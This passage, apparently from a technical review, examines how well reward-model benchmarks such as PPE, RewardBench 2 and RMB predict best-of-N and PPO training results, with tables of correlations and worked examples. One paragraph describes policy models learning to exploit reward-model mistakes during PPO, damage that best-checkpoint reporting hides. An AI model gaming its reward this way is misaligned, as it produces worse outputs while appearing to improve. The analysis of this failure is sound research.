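PPE's test votes, seven-eighths of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that has learned what Arena visitors like will do well on the test and will also train a language model that they like. The experiment therefore shows that PPE can predict success on Chatbot Arena. PPE may be a weaker predictor for a company whose users differ from Arena visitors, such as lawyers or schoolchildren.

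Some prompts may also appear in both the test and the training set. The team drew PPE's 16,038 pairs and the 7,000 training prompts from the same pool of at most 50,000 Arena conversations. It says that the MMLU-Pro and MATH prompts used in training are not in PPE, but does not say this about the Arena prompts. If the team chose the Arena training prompts without regard to the test set, about a third or more of them would also be in PPE. The benchmark would then partly measure how well each reward model judges the prompts used in training, which would raise the correlation, as reused prompts do elsewhere.

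The voters may also overlap. The paper reports 6,120 people for both the test votes and the votes on the trained models. The two groups voted on different sets of chatbots, so one of the counts is probably wrong.

There are good reasons to use Arena both for PPE's benchmark votes and for measuring the trained models. Arena visitors bring their own requests and don't know which model they are judging, so their votes are closer to real use than a score on MATH. A fairer test of PPE would keep the Arena votes as the benchmark but measure the trained models on another site or with different people.

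### Picking the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a larger scale by using 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of AI2's Tulu 3 chatbot that had been through instruction training but not RLHF. It wrote 16 responses to each question in seven downstream evaluations: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (facts) and HumanEval+ (programming). For each reward model, the team calculated what Tulu would have scored if it had always given the response that the reward model ranked first.

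Average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven evaluations correlated at 0.87. Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best predictor, perhaps because noticing a false statement helps with almost any task. The Math domain predicted results on mathematics and programming especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, and Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skills these two domains cover.

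With 113 reward models, chance affects the correlation much less than in PPE's experiment. But the team trained many of them itself, with small changes to the same recipe, so they provide less evidence than 113 unrelated models would. The models also vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

The 0.87 correlation was measured with a weak language model that often fails on the questions. The team also tried three stronger models, the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of their 16 responses were correct to show how well a reward model chooses among them. With these models, even the downstream evaluations no longer correlated with each other. A developer using a stronger model would need harder questions to find out whether RewardBench 2 still predicts the results.

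Zhou and colleagues, who created RMB, used reward models for best-of-N sampling on external tests of chatbots and found that RMB's scores predicted the results better than RewardBench's did. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two benchmarks differ in their prompts, labels and tasks.

The comparison of RMB's two formats is more informative. In one, the reward model must choose between two responses, and in the other, it must score one response above several worse ones. Both formats draw on the same collection of user prompts and GPT-4 ratings, and the second predicted the results better. This supports testing with more than two responses, at least for developers who plan to use best-of-N sampling. The advantage might not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the second format closely resembles best-of-N sampling.

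### The same reward models in reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO in 17 separate runs, each using a different one of their reward models. The prompts came from the dataset AI2 had used for Tulu 3's preference training. The team measured each trained model's average score on nine downstream evaluations. The SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

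| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu's preference data or a mixture | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

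The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the language models trained with them differ by only 1.2. The best language model scored 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.5 on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues conclude that RewardBench 2 can identify reward models that are too poor to use, but that PPO gives similar results with any decent one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) had reached a similar conclusion.

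The way the team chose its results may have narrowed the differences between reward models. For each reward model, it reports the best intermediate version of the policy model trained with it, across several training settings. A poor reward model often improves the policy model at first and damages it later, as the policy model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Reporting the best version hides that damage, which a developer without good downstream tests might not notice in time.

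The three reward models built on Llama had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and picked the best responses in the best-of-16 test, but gave poor results when used for training. Training with the top scorer raised Tulu's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training with a deliberately bad reward model, which scored 22.1 on RewardBench 2, raised it to 54.2.

Differences in training data can't explain all of this. One Llama-based reward model was trained only on Tulu's preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as two of the Tulu-based reward models. The policy model trained with it scored 56.4, while those trained with the two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3. Repeating the policy training with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't close the gap.

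Malik and colleagues recommend using a reward model built on the same model family as the policy model. They suggest that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. This is sensible advice for anyone with a similar setup, but the evidence comes from three reward models, one policy model and one training algorithm. All 17 reward models also had to use the same tokenizer as Tulu, which excluded unrelated families such as Qwen.

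Skywork's experiments don't fit the rule neatly. When Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen policy model, their Llama-based V2 reward model gave a better result than a smaller one built on Qwen. This shows that a mismatch in family doesn't always ruin training, but it doesn't refute the rule, because the two reward models also differ in size.

The cause of the mismatch problem is still unclear. Llama-based reward models did best in the best-of-16 test, where Tulu wrote all the responses, so the problem can't simply be that they judge Tulu's writing badly. It must depend on something else, such as how Tulu's responses change during training, the different prompts, or the size of the scores.

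### Why accuracy is not enough

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) questions whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how useful the model is. Liu and colleagues cite it among several papers that found a weak or negative relationship between RewardBench scores and performance in use.

One reason is that a benchmark and a policy model don't encounter errors equally often. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives its highest scores to responses with a certain flaw, such as invented references, and that 5% of a language model's responses have this flaw. If a benchmark pairs two random responses, about 9.5% of the pairs contain exactly one flawed response, so the reward model still gets about 90% of the pairs right. But a set of 16 responses contains at least one flawed response with probability

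$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56.$$

Best-of-16 sampling would therefore return a flawed response 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning could do worse, because the policy model would learn to write such responses more often. Another reward model that also scored 90% but made its errors at random would cause much less harm.

According to Malik and colleagues, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that success in RLHF also depends on how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy model's responses to the same prompt.

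A simple case shows why. Suppose a policy model gives one of two answers, which the reward model scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and gives the first with probability $p$. Training adjusts a number $\theta$ that makes the first answer more likely, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average score changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2\big] = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2).$$

If both answers are equally likely and one reward model scores the better answer 2 points higher, the rate is 0.5. If another reward model scores it only 0.02 points higher, the rate is 0.005, so the push towards the better answer is a hundred times weaker. Both models rank the answers correctly, so they would get the same accuracy on a benchmark, and best-of-N sampling would give the same result with either.

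Developers can multiply all scores by a constant, which solves the problem if a reward model just uses small numbers. Scaling doesn't help if the scores differ a lot between prompts but hardly differ among responses to the same prompt. The variation also depends on the policy model, since $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when that model nearly always gives the same answer. The same reward model can therefore give a clear signal to one policy model and almost none to another.

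PPE's DPO experiment couldn't detect this problem, because it used only the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment could have, but their paper doesn't report how much the scores varied. Measuring that variation would take little compute, because it requires only a sample of the policy model's responses and no training.

### How three bad models change the correlations

The 17 reward models in the PPO experiment also have published scores on five benchmarks. The table uses those scores to show how well each benchmark correlates with the models' results in use, with and without the three deliberately bad reward models.

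| Benchmark | Best-of-16, all 17 | Best-of-16, without the bad three | PPO, all 17 | PPO, without the bad three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, preference set | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness set | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

Across all 17 models, every benchmark seems to predict both best-of-16 and PPO results well. Without the three bad models, the correlations with best-of-16 results fall and those with PPO results become negative. The negative correlations come mainly from the Llama-based reward models, which have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results. They don't mean that a lower score makes a reward model better for PPO training. Among the nine reward models that suited the policy model, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores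 and PPO results is about −0.26, and the PPO results are so close together that this could easily be chance.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's preference set is 0.89 over all 17 models and about 0.46 over the 14. The worst model, which was trained on reversed labels, agreed with 36.2% of PPE's votes, while the 14 agreed with between 59.5% and 63.5%. That one model accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the vote scores (measured as squared distance from the average), so the 0.89 largely reflects its low scores on both benchmarks. Removing the weakest of the 14 on both benchmarks lowers the correlation from 0.46 to 0.14.

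A developer rarely needs a benchmark to reject a reward model that scores bad answers above good ones. Choosing between several good models is harder. Correlations calculated without the bad models are more relevant to that choice, but they are also much less certain. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.9.

Results from other reward models confirm how much the selection matters. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found only weak correlations between benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. But some groups in the same paper's main table show strong agreement between RewardBench 2 and PPE's preference set:

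| Reward models | Number | Average on RewardBench 2 | Average on PPE's votes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older open models | 8 | 70.1 | 62.2 | 0.80 |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 | 6 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 0.99 |
| Both groups together | 14 | 70.2 | 64.7 | 0.47 |

Within each group, models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the other. The groups have almost the same average score on RewardBench 2, but the V2 models agree with the votes about six percentage points more often, which weakens the correlation when the groups are combined. The six V2 models share a training method and differ mainly in size, so the 0.99 correlation may reflect little more than larger models doing better on both tests.

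The correlation between two benchmarks can therefore be 0.99, 0.89, 0.47 or 0.14, depending on which reward models a researcher includes. A published correlation is hard to interpret without a list of the models and their scores. Malik and colleagues provide this list for their 17 models.

### Whether new prompts improve prediction

RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the best-of-16 results of the 14 reward models, compared with 0.43 for RewardBench scores. The improvement could come from the new prompts or from the other differences between the benchmarks, in domains, format and wrong answers.

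The gap in correlation also depends on two of the 14 reward models, the ones trained only on Skywork's preference data. RewardBench ranks them fourth and fifth and RewardBench 2 ranks them sixth and seventh, but they came 12th and 13th in the best-of-16 test. Without them, the correlations are nearly the same, at 0.86 for RewardBench 2 and 0.80 for RewardBench. Malik and colleagues describe Skywork's data as a selection that produces reward models with very high scores on existing benchmarks. If the selection suits RewardBench in particular, new prompts may have helped RewardBench 2 avoid some of that overestimate, but two models are too few to establish this.

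The other benchmarks in the comparison give little evidence that new prompts are the main reason a benchmark predicts performance. RM-Bench takes most of its prompts from the same sources as RewardBench, but its correlation with the best-of-16 results is 0.81, higher than RewardBench 2's. PPE's correctness set takes all its prompts from existing tests and has a correlation of 0.85. PPE's preference set has new prompts from real users and the highest correlation, 0.88, but it also uses a different kind of label. The comparison includes only 14 models, so the order of these benchmarks could easily change in another sample.

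In RewardBench 2, the Factuality and Focus domains both use new prompts from chatbot users, but Factuality predicted the best-of-16 results better than any other domain did, while Focus was one of the weaker predictors. How well a domain predicts performance seems to depend more on what it tests than on whether its prompts are new.

Some of the older benchmarks share prompt sources with the seven evaluations, which might give them an unfair advantage. RewardBench shares sources with three of the seven, but it still had the lowest correlation of the five benchmarks when the bad models were excluded. Any advantage from shared prompts was therefore too small to make up for its weaknesses.

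Replacing shared prompts with new ones should, by itself, lower the correlation, because shared prompts can inflate it. The lower figure would better reflect how the reward model will do on new requests.
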